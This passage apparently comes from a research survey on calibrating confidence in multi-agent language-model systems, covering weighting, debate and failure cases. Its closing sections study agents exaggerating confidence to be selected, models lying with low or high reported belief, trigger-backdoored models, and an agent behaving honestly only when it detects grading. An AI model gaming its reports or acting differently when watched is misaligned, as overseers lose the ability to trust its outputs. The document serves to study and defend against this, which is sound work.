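
All these results assume that someone marks every model's answer to every question. This is easy for a quiz or a forecast, where a single correct answer can be used to mark all the models. The assumption is stranger for programs, because if the tests are available when the coordinator has to choose, it can run them on all 18 programs and pick one that passes, without using confidence.

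In many real systems, only the chosen answer would be graded. Armstrong simulated this by giving full feedback on the easier workload, then updating only the model with the highest corrected confidence on each new question.

| Change of workload | ECE, all answers marked | ECE, only the chosen one marked |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval to BigCodeBench | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| MBPP to BigCodeBench | 0.12 | 0.42 |
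| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| GSM8K to MATH | 0.03 | 0.09 |

This is mostly because nine models now share 144 outcomes, which is 16 each if they take turns. At a rate of 0.04, about half of a model's initial error remains after 16 updates, and the delay calculation gives an ECE of 0.50, close to the measured 0.46. The rivals still did worse than MARGIN, with an ECE between about 0.55 and 0.64 after HumanEval.

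On the longer HumanEval tests, where accuracy changed little, seeing only the outcome of the chosen answer did no measurable harm. Armstrong suggests that a coordinator could also grade a few of the rejected answers from time to time, but did not test this.

### Weighting agents by their record

Other systems give evidence on whether knowing each agent's record improves the group's answer, though they use the record in different ways. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DarkForest*, had three small models answer independently, then grouped identical answers and scored each group. Each supporting agent contributes roughly

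(its accuracy on marked examples) × (0.5 + c)

and the program multiplies the sum by a factor for how reliable that particular combination of agents has been. It also discounts badly formatted answers and agents known to make similar mistakes.

Here the calibrated quantity is the agent's accuracy. The agent's own confidence goes in unadjusted, and it can only scale a vote between 0.5 and 1.5. Removing the calibration in stages gave these accuracies on 500 questions each:

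| Weights | MATH | LegalBench |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all agents | 71.2% | 65.2% |
| Each agent's accuracy | 76.8% | 66.6% |
| Full scoring rule | 76.8% | 67.2% |

The gain is 28 questions on MATH and 7 to 10 on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks. Li and colleagues used only 100 marked examples for each benchmark, but an accuracy is much easier to estimate than a curve. With three agents, accuracy weights seldom let one agent overrule two that agree. They matter most when all three disagree, because equal weights would then offer no better option than choosing at random.

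Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, used confidence to set the models' weights, adapting a method that the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed for panels of human experts. Each model answers some questions with known answers, and its weight is proportional to e raised to its average log score, the negative of its log loss. Each model has a separate weight for each subject. The group's forecast is the weighted average of the models' unadjusted probabilities.

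| Panel and test | Best single model | Equal weights | Accuracy weights | Log-score weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three similar models, MMLU | 93.8% | 93.9% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| Three similar models, MMLU-Pro | 87.8% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 88.0% |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU | 93.5% | 92.1% | 92.7% | 94.3% |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU-Pro | 88.0% | 83.8% | 85.3% | 87.8% |

The weights helped more in the mixed panel, as one would expect, since there is little to gain from telling apart three models that are about equally good. Log-score weights also beat accuracy weights in the mixed panel, by 1.6 and 2.5 points. Perhaps a model's confidence carries information about its reliability that its accuracy does not, but the log score may also just spread the weights further apart, which would have a similar effect. On MMLU-Pro, combining seven models this way did no better than using Claude Sonnet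 4.6 alone.

### Multiplying probabilities

A group that multiplies its agents' probabilities depends much more on calibration than one that counts votes. Suppose four agents each give option X a probability of 0.6 and option Y 0.4. Together they favour X by about 5 to 1. If a fifth agent gives X a probability of 0.01, Y wins by about 20 to 1. If the fifth agent gives X a probability of 0.2 instead, X still wins.

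MA-PoP, which Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, propose, works this way. Five models each answer a multiple-choice question five times. A separate language model scores how well every response matches every option, and a small neural network turns the scores into probabilities. The program averages these for each agent and then multiplies across agents. Here is the accuracy with the network, with a single temperature in its place, and with neither:

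| Test | No calibration | One temperature | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, medicine | 85.7% | 87.1% | 87.9% |
| MMLU, formal logic | 63.9% | 63.5% | 73.7% |
| HellaSwag | 83.3% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 85.0% | 86.3% | 88.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 55.7% | 55.7% | 59.0% |
| MedMCQA | 61.0% | 61.3% | 64.7% |

The network helped on all six tests, but each has at most 300 questions, and the largest gain was on formal logic, which has 126. It also lowered the ECE of four models on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 0.20–0.29 to 0.03–0.11.

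However, all five agents share one network, trained on a few hundred questions from all the datasets, so this is not per-agent calibration. The network corrects the step that turns text into probabilities, but it doesn't correct for any differences in how far each agent should be trusted.

The single temperature did poorly because it raises every agent's probabilities to the same power, 1/T, which cannot change which option has the largest product. It can change the winner in MA-PoP only because the program applies it to each response before averaging the five responses. Averaged over the six tests, accuracy was 0.3 points lower with the single temperature than with no calibration.

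Giving each agent its own temperature could change the winning answer, and MA-PoP's experiments test this fairly directly with a log-linear pool. The pool raises each agent's probabilities to a power fitted for that agent before multiplying them, which is equivalent to fitting separate temperatures. It used the same neural network as MA-PoP, which keeps the powers equal, but was less accurate on all six tests, by 1.3 to 6.0 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data, and shrinking the fitted powers toward equality would have been worth trying.

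### Showing confidence in a debate

In a debate, agents read each other's answers and may change their own, so correcting their confidence can affect what they say as well as which answer wins. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) built ConfMAD, a system in which GPT-4o-mini debated either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4. Each model's confidence was corrected using a fit to its own first-round answers, and both debaters saw the corrected confidence. At the end, the more confident model's answer won.

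Accuracy generally rose. With Llama as the partner, Platt scaling of token probabilities gave 83.3% on MMLU, compared with 78.3% for a debate without confidence and 82.0% for Llama alone. Some of the gain over the debate without confidence comes from having any tie-breaker, because that debate has to settle disagreements between two agents at random. The debaters' own answers also improved, which a tie-breaker cannot explain. Llama's final answers on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, went from 69.3% to 75.1% correct.

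These comparisons do not isolate the effect of calibration, because the baseline debates use no confidence rather than uncorrected confidence. But they show that the choice of correction matters. Platt scaling beat histogram binning in all 16 comparisons, probably because binning gives many answers the same confidence. With Phi-4 on BIGGSM, a set of long arithmetic problems, debate with binned stated confidences scored 67.5%, below the 69.3% for debate without confidences. Phi-4 alone scored 76.0%, better than every debate.

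Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, went further and combined the confidences from before and after a debate. They paired up small open models, 30 pairs in all, and gave each model a beta calibration, a map with three parameters:

b = sigmoid(r ln c − s ln(1 − c) + t)

Setting r = s gives Platt scaling, and r = s = 1 with t = 0 leaves confidence unchanged. After the debate, an agent's new answer replaces its old one only if the log-odds of its confidence have risen by more than a fitted threshold. If the two agents then agree, the program adds their log-odds; if they disagree, it takes the more confident agent's answer and subtracts the other agent's log-odds from that agent's.

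Even when each agent is calibrated, their combined confidence may not be, so it needs its own correction. If two agents agree on an answer with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, adding their log-odds gives a combined confidence of 0.90. This is too high if both are repeating the same evidence, as they may well be after a debate. Elahi and colleagues therefore multiply the combined log-odds by a fitted discount. The median discount was 0.65, which lowers the 0.90 in the example to 0.81. For sequence probabilities, the discount lowered the average ECE from 0.100 to 0.055.

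The combined confidences were clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, on a measure that tracks accuracy as the system drops its least confident answers. They had little effect on the answers themselves. Weighted F1 (an accuracy measure that allows for unequal classes) changed by −0.9 to +3.4 points compared with the better model of each pair working alone. An ordinary debate did better on MMLU, and a debate held only when the agents disagreed did better on hate-speech detection.

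Elahi and colleagues also tried ConfMAD's final rule by itself, choosing the answer of whichever agent had the higher calibrated confidence after an ordinary debate. On all five benchmarks, the rule's F1 score was within a point of the score from always using the agent that had done better on the validation data. They never removed the beta calibration, so its contribution is unknown.

### Why the gains differ

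The table collects comparisons that changed the treatment of the agents and left the rest of the system alone.

| System | Fitted for each agent | Compared with | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARGIN, Armstrong | Ratio of accuracy to confidence | Raw confidence | +0.8, +4.3, +14.0 |
| DarkForest, Li and colleagues | Accuracy | Equal weights | +1.4, +5.6 |
| Seven mixed models, Zheng and Zhang | Log score | Equal weights | +2.2, +4.0 |
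| Three similar models, Zheng and Zhang | Log score | Equal weights | +0.2, +2.0 |
| Log-linear pool, Zhang and colleagues | Power | Equal powers | −1.3 to −6.0 |

Much of the variation comes from each system's baseline. MARGIN gained 14 points over a vote that gave too much weight to the wrong models. A vote that ignored confidence and counted every agent equally would have been a tougher comparison. The agents' abilities also matter, because when they are nearly equal, even perfect knowledge of their records changes few decisions.

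The log-linear pool was the hardest to fit. It had to learn five powers from a few hundred questions, and a shared network had already calibrated its input probabilities, so it had less to correct and was more likely to fit noise.

It is also unclear how much of the corrections' success comes from confidence. Take a model that states 0.95 every time and is right 60% of the time. MARGIN gives all its answers a belief of 0.6, which is just its accuracy, and DarkForest would give it nearly the same weight relative to other agents that also state 0.95. Weighting by corrected confidence differs from weighting by accuracy only when a model's confidence varies and the variation is informative. To measure the benefit, someone would have to run the same agents under the same voting rule, weighting them first by accuracy alone and then by corrected confidence. Window accuracy, one of the methods compared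 in Armstrong's calibration tests, would have served as the accuracy-only version, but the selection experiment did not include it.

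## Where per-agent scaling fails

Per-agent scaling uses an agent's past answers to adjust its confidence in the next one, and it fits each agent separately. It can fail when the next question is of a different kind from the earlier ones, when the grading of those answers was unreliable, when several agents make the same mistake, or when an agent has something to gain from the confidence it reports. Most of these problems can be partly fixed, usually with more data than the scaling itself needs.

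### One agent, several patterns of error

A single temperature assumes that an agent errs in the same direction on everything. Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox (2026) found in *BALAR* that this can be false even for one model inside one program. BALAR lets a language model ask clarifying questions before it answers. The program keeps a probability for each possible answer and updates it by Bayes' rule after every reply, using the model's rough judgements ("likely", "neutral", "unlikely").

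Echarghaoui and colleagues fitted a temperature to the final probabilities for each model on each task. Three models worked on both 140 medical cases and 100 detective cases. Every fitted temperature was above 1 on the medical cases and below 1 on the detective cases, so the same models were overconfident about diagnoses and underconfident about who committed the murder. With two possible answers, one of the medical temperatures, 3.9, would lower a confidence of 0.7 to 0.55, and one of the detective temperatures, 0.47, would raise it to 0.86.

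For these models, any shared temperature other than 1 moves confidence the wrong way on one of the two tasks. A temperature fitted to both tasks together could easily be close to 1, which would make the model look as if it needs no correction.

BALAR passes each case to the model for a final decision instead of outputting its own most probable answer. On the medical cases, Qwen2.5-32B's final decisions were right 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for the most probable answers. On the detective cases, they were right 47% of the time, compared with 63%. A temperature fitted to BALAR's probabilities therefore does not calibrate confidence in the answers that users receive.

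Borrowed scaling parameters can also do harm. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried a fixed correction from earlier work that found language models hedge their forecasts toward 0.5. The correction multiplies the log-odds by √3, equivalent to a temperature of 0.58, so a forecast of 0.7 becomes 0.81. On 1,587 forecasting questions, it worsened the Brier score of a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search from 0.1517 to 0.1542. It also made contradictions worse, because if the forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to both an event and its opposite, the correction raises both to 0.67.

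The loss in accuracy is small, and nobody had fitted the coefficient to this forecaster, so the result is evidence against copying a parameter but not against fitting one.

The best fix is to fit separate parameters for each kind of work and shrink them toward the agent's overall correction. In Shen's comparison, fitting one temperature per model and task halved the error, which supports this approach. But someone has to sort each question by kind before its answer is known, and each kind needs its own marked answers. Updating the correction as outcomes arrive, as MARGIN does, helps only after the agent has answered some of the new questions.

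### An agent that is more confident when it is wrong

Suppose an agent gives four answers with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and only the last two are right. The table shows the beliefs that three of the one-parameter maps produce when each is fitted by minimizing log loss.

| Stated confidence | Outcome | Temperature (infinite) | Odds factor (0.30) | Ratio (0.59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Wrong | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
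| 0.8 | Wrong | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 0.7 | Right | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | Right | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Brier score: 0.425 | | 0.250 | 0.413 | 0.317 |

The odds factor and the ratio lower all four beliefs, but the wrong answers still have higher beliefs than the right ones. No order-preserving map can do better here than a constant 0.5, which is what an infinite temperature gives. The AUROC is 0 before correction and at best 0.5 after.

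Only a map that reverses the order would separate the answers. Platt scaling can do this with a negative slope, and on these four answers the slope would diverge to minus infinity, giving the wrong answers a belief of 0 and the right ones a belief of 1. Four answers are too few to justify that conclusion. Two right and two wrong answers can be ranked in six different orders, so an agent whose confidence is unrelated to correctness would produce this pattern one time in six. Even with 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the AUROC of such an agent has a standard error of about 0.06, so an observed AUROC would have to be below about 0.39 before chance became an unlikely explanation.

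Complete inversion within one agent seems to be rare. All of Shen's fitted slopes were positive, and Armstrong found inversion only between models, where correcting each model separately does help. Partial inversion is easier to imagine, since an agent might report modest confidence in obscure facts that it mostly gets right and full confidence in a popular misconception. Its overall AUROC could still be fairly high, but no function of its confidence alone would identify the misconceptions.

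Fixing this requires information besides the confidence, such as the kind of question or the features of the agent's run that Zhang, Xiong and Wu used. If none is available, the observer should use the agent's average accuracy as the confidence for every answer.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

A noisy judge distorts the fit because it marks some answers wrongly. A different problem arises when competent people disagree, as they do about blurry pictures or borderline diagnoses. The usual practice is to treat the majority's label as the truth.

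Suppose an agent states a confidence of 0.9 on 100 questions and always gives the experts' majority answer. The experts are unanimous on 50 of the questions and split 70 to 30 on the rest. If the majority answer counts as correct, the agent is right on all 100, so the fitted temperature falls to zero and the agent's scaled confidence rises to 1. But an expert picked at random would agree with the agent only 85% of the time, and lowering its confidence to 0.85 takes a temperature of 1.27.

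Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, prove that the bias runs in this direction for classifiers that are already accurate on the ambiguous items. With two possible answers the proof is short. Let c be the agent's confidence, above 0.5, and let q be the share of experts who agree with its answer, where q is more than half. Temperature scaling gives the belief b = sigmoid(logit(c) / T). The log loss on this answer is

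against the majority: −ln b

against a random expert, on average: −q ln b − (1 − q) ln(1 − b)

Subtracting the first from the second leaves

(1 − q) × ln(b / (1 − b)) = (1 − q) × logit(c) / T

The loss against individual experts equals the majority-label loss plus a positive term that falls as the temperature T rises. Adding this term can only raise the best T. Fitting to majority labels omits it, so the fitted temperature is too low.

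If the majority rejects the agent's answer, the missing term has the opposite sign, and fitting to majority labels raises the temperature. The net bias is toward overconfidence only if the agent agrees with the majority on most of the disputed items, as a good agent will.

Tao and colleagues first show the effect on artificial data with one ambiguous cluster, where 70% of labels are one class and 30% another. Fitting to majority labels gave a temperature of 0.62. ECE against the majority labels fell from 0.033 to 0.011, but ECE against individual labels rose from 0.063 to 0.096, which a check against only the majority labels would have missed.

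They then used real annotations from two datasets. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each small photograph. ChaosNLI has 100 human labels for each pair of sentences, judging whether the first implies the second. The table gives the ECE against individual annotators.

| Temperature fitted to | CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.050 | 0.278 | 0.360 |
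| Majority labels | 0.043 | 0.106 | 0.116 |
| All annotations | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.035 |
| One random annotation per item | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.032 |

On real data, fitting to majority labels still beats no correction, but the correction is much too small. On CIFAR-10H, majority labels gave a temperature of 2.03, while the full set of annotations gave 3.18. A more flexible map does not solve this. Dirichlet calibration, which mixes the scores of all the classes, had an ECE of 0.045 on CIFAR-10H when fitted to majority labels, slightly worse than a single temperature.

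The last row is the useful one in practice because a randomly chosen annotation gives the same loss on average as the full set, so a project can keep one raw label per item and skip the vote. However, the estimate is noisier with fewer items. In the CIFAR-10H fit, which used 5,000 images, the random choice of annotator alone gave the temperature a standard deviation of 0.04, which would grow to about 0.4 with 50 images. For an agent with a short record, the fit needs every available annotation, with y set to the share of experts who agree with the answer rather than to 0 or 1.

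Majority labels are still the correct outcome for some purposes, such as predicting whether a panel of doctors would endorse a diagnosis, but not for predicting whether the next doctor will agree.

### Correct beliefs that add up to a wrong one

Suppose two agents answer yes/no questions. Each always assigns a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, so both are perfectly calibrated. Their errors may be independent, or the agents may always get the same questions wrong.

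| | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 64% | 32% | 4% | 94% |
| Identical errors | 80% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

When the two agents agree, an observer who multiplies their odds gets 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. This is correct in the first row and much too high in the second. With five agents that always fail together, the same calculation gives 0.999, but the answer is still right only 80% of the time.

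Each agent's own record is the same in both rows, so no parameter fitted to one agent at a time can distinguish the two rows. The observer needs a record of how the agents perform together. Elahi and colleagues' fitted discount on summed log-odds is a simple way to use such a record. For the identical pair, the correct discount is 0.5.

*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in both directions when the share of agents giving an answer is used as the group's confidence. When agents worked alone on school mathematics, the vote share was too low because the wrong agents scattered over many answers. It was too high on questions that invite misconceptions when each agent passed its answer to the next in a chain, because agents converged on the same mistake.

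Their method, CAGE-CAL, runs the same agents on each question with and without communication, and builds a graph of the group for each run. The links record who could see whose answer, and how often two agents had succeeded or failed together on similar questions. Further links join agents that share a model family, a role or an answer. A neural network reads both graphs and the difference between them, then estimates the chance that the group is right. Averaged over five benchmarks and five ways of connecting the agents, the results were:

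| Group confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.180 | 0.728 |
| Vote share with Platt scaling | 0.082 | 0.728 |
| Best earlier trained method (DiscoUQ-LLM) | 0.071 | 0.735 |
| CAGE-CAL | 0.056 | 0.836 |

Platt scaling more than halved the ECE but did not change the AUROC. CAGE-CAL's main contribution is better separation of right answers from wrong ones. It also performed well when the agents were connected in a way that was not in its training data, with an ECE of 0.066 and an AUROC of 0.822.

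The counterfactual run, in which the agents do not communicate, matters less than the method's name implies. It raised AUROC by less than a point over the 0.813 reached with only the graph of the communicating agents. The largest gain was on BBH, a mixture of many reasoning tasks, where AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.90. The network also receives a numerical summary of each agent's answer, so it may partly have learned to recognise the easier tasks.

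CAGE-CAL needs marked answers for the whole group. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) tries to do without them by estimating one reliability for each of nine small models from their pattern of agreement alone. The program starts with a guess at each model's reliability and uses it to work out which answers are probably true. It then re-estimates each reliability from how often the model gave those answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. A model with reliability π gets the voting weight ln(πm / (1 − π)), where m is the number of rival answers.

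The jury answered 76.9% of 1,560 questions correctly, about two percentage points more than its best member and roughly the same as a version with weights fitted to graded answers. That accuracy is impressive for a method that uses no answer key.

The jury's probabilities can be misleading because the calculation assumes that the models err independently given the true answer. Three near-copies of one model would agree constantly, and the program could treat their shared mistakes as correct answers and rate all three as highly reliable. The default settings also count eight samples from one model as eight separate pieces of evidence. If a model that is right 70% of the time gives the same answer eight times and there is one rival answer, the odds become (0.7 / 0.3)⁸, or nearly 900 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.999. When the reliabilities are fixed, this overcounting doesn't change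 which answer wins, so the jury can be quite accurate but still severely overconfident.

Rozza and colleagues also describe a version with a "lure", a wrong answer that may attract a whole group of related models on a given question. Each model has its own susceptibility to the lure. This version addresses shared mistakes directly, but they keep the independent version as the default. With either version, an observer who needs a probability should fit one more correction to the group's final belief, which again requires marked answers.

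### Agents that respond to how their reports are used

An agent might change the confidence it reports because someone is about to act on it, but scaling treats the report as a measurement unaffected by its use.

Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, argues that this spoils a group's belief even if nobody intends to cheat. Each agent has a calibrated belief, and the Brier score rewards it for its own report. Wang assumes that the true probability, given everyone's beliefs, is their average. For two agents,

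P(y = 1 | b₁, b₂) = (b₁ + b₂) / 2

The first agent's best report is the probability of y given b₁, which is halfway between b₁ and the value it expects for b₂. Wang concludes that if beliefs are positively correlated and average less than 0.5, agents will report probabilities that are too low and the group will miss rare events. The proof covers two agents, and Wang conjectures the formula for larger groups. In a simulation with five agents, the group missed 7.25 times as many positive cases as it would have with truthful reports.

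The assumptions are inconsistent unless the agents always hold the same belief. If the first agent is calibrated, the probability of y given b₁ is b₁. By the formula above, the expected value of b₂ given b₁ is then also b₁, and by symmetry the expected value of b₁ given b₂ is b₂. The averages of b₁b₂, b₁² and b₂² must therefore be equal, so the average of (b₁ − b₂)² is zero. This means the two beliefs are always equal, and the best report is that shared belief. The same argument works for any number of agents.

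The result still fails without calibration. Each agent's best report is the probability of y given what it believes. Over many cases, these probabilities average out to the actual frequency of y, so they cannot be too low overall.

Calibrated agents can form a miscalibrated group even when incentives play no part. When the two independent agents from the earlier example both assign 0.8, the correct combined belief is 0.94, but averaging gives 0.8.

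Wang's remedy is to pay each agent according to how much its report improves the group's decision. This is a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. Wang states that it makes truthful reporting best for every agent, whatever the others do. That normally requires a rule that picks the best decision given the reports, and a plain average may not do this. Suppose the group should act when the probability exceeds 0.3. One agent believes 0.35 and another reports an uninformative 0.2. If the first agent reports truthfully, the average is 0.275 and the group does nothing. The agent can improve the decision by reporting 0.45 instead, which raises the average to 0.325.

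*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of strategic reporting. Six language-model agents each proposed a contribution to a task and stated how likely it was to be relevant. The coordinator kept the two with the highest confidence. The same models then reported their confidence again under different payoffs described in the prompt, with the contributions, evidence and initial confidences held fixed.

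When agents were rewarded for being selected, their reported confidence rose by 0.218 compared with a neutral repeat, and 95.8% of those that could cross the cut-off by exaggerating did so. Adding a Brier score to the reward reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed.

A proper loss fails here because the agent is also rewarded for being selected. Exaggerating its confidence by d increases an agent's expected Brier penalty by ηd², where η is the weight on the score, while crossing the selection cut-off brings a fixed benefit. When η = 1, an agent whose confidence is 0.70 but who must report 0.75 to be selected loses only 0.0025 by exaggerating, so it gains overall if selection is worth 0.1. However large η is, some agents will be close enough to the cut-off to gain from a small exaggeration.

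Zhou and colleagues propose audited pivot scoring to remove this incentive. The agent's payment has these parts:

- It subtracts the benefit of being selected.
- It subtracts the loss in expected value that the agent's presence imposes on the others, for instance by displacing one of them.
- If a random audit picks the contribution, it adds a reward for being selected and relevant, plus a Brier-type score for the report. It divides both by the audit probability, so an audit rate of one in ten means payments ten times as large.

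Reporting the true belief is then provably the unique best choice. The proof assumes that agents care only about their average payoff in the current round and cannot change their contributions after seeing the rules. It also assumes that the coordinator knows the exact benefit of selection and cancels it, and that audits are independent of the reports. If the coordinator overlooks any benefit, agents again have a reason to exaggerate near the cut-off.

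In a second test, the agents could use a tool that computed the expected payoff of every possible report.

| Payoff | Mean distance from the agent's own belief | Crossed the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Selection benefit plus Brier score | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| Benefit cancelled, Brier score only | 0.007 | 2.1% |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from cancelling the benefit agents get from being selected. The simpler scheme in the middle row also matched the selection made under honest reporting more often, 92.5% of the time compared with 85.5%. The easiest way to counter strategic reporting is therefore to avoid rewarding agents for being chosen, either in their prompts or in their training.

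Honest confidence reports can still be inaccurate. With both remedies in place, the Brier scores were 0.412 and 0.403, far worse than the 0.25 that a constant 0.5 would get. Truthful reporting reveals what the agent believes, but the observer still has to scale it. Scaling alone can also correct steady exaggeration, because the exaggeration shows up in the agent's record. It fails if the agent learns that its reports are being discounted and exaggerates more to compensate. Eventually every report is 1, which leaves no information to scale.

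### Confidence in an answer the agent knows is false

A scaled score is the observer's probability that an answer is right, so it is not evidence of what the agent internally represents as true. This matters most when an agent deceives, because it might report high confidence in a claim it internally represents as false. Whether models do this depends on how they are asked about their confidence.

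In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely each of their answers was to be factually correct ("belief") and, separately, how firmly the model could defend the answer if challenged ("commitment"). The researchers tested three open models. Some questions came with an instruction to give a false answer, and others came with only pressures or conflicting incentives. Another model read the reasoning and the answer and judged whether the response was deceptive.

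Deceptive answers mostly came with low reported belief and higher commitment. When Qwen3-32B was told to state a falsehood plainly on one benchmark, its reported belief fell by 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its commitment fell by less. Its reported belief stayed low when it was shown its answer again in a new conversation, without the instruction to deceive. Further prompting and fine-tuning easily raised commitment but affected belief less.

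Using low reported belief to detect deception gave an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the model had been told to deceive, and up to 0.89 when it had not. In the instructed cases, the model had no particular reason to hide the falsehood from whoever asked whether the statement was correct.

If an agent reports a low probability for its own lie, per-agent scaling with an increasing map gives the lie a low belief too. But a model could answer a vague prompt such as "how confident are you?" with its commitment rather than the probability that its answer is correct. People also favor commitment. When Asad and colleagues showed readers pairs of deceptive answers, the readers said they would rather follow the one with higher commitment in 78% of comparisons. A coordinator should therefore ask explicitly about factual correctness, preferably in a separate conversation.

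Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions falsely when the prompt contained a harmless trigger, such as an informal greeting or a morning timestamp. Some of these models reported high belief in the false answers, and the signal weakened.

A fitted correction offers little protection against such a model. If the trigger appears in one question in a thousand, a record of 500 marked answers has a 61% chance of containing no example. Parameters fitted to such a record would describe the agent's honest answers accurately but assign the same high belief to its false ones. An agent that could detect when its answers were being marked would not need a rare trigger, because it could answer honestly only in those cases. Marking a random sample of answers during normal use, without letting the agent know which ones, at least gives the record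 a chance of including the false answers.
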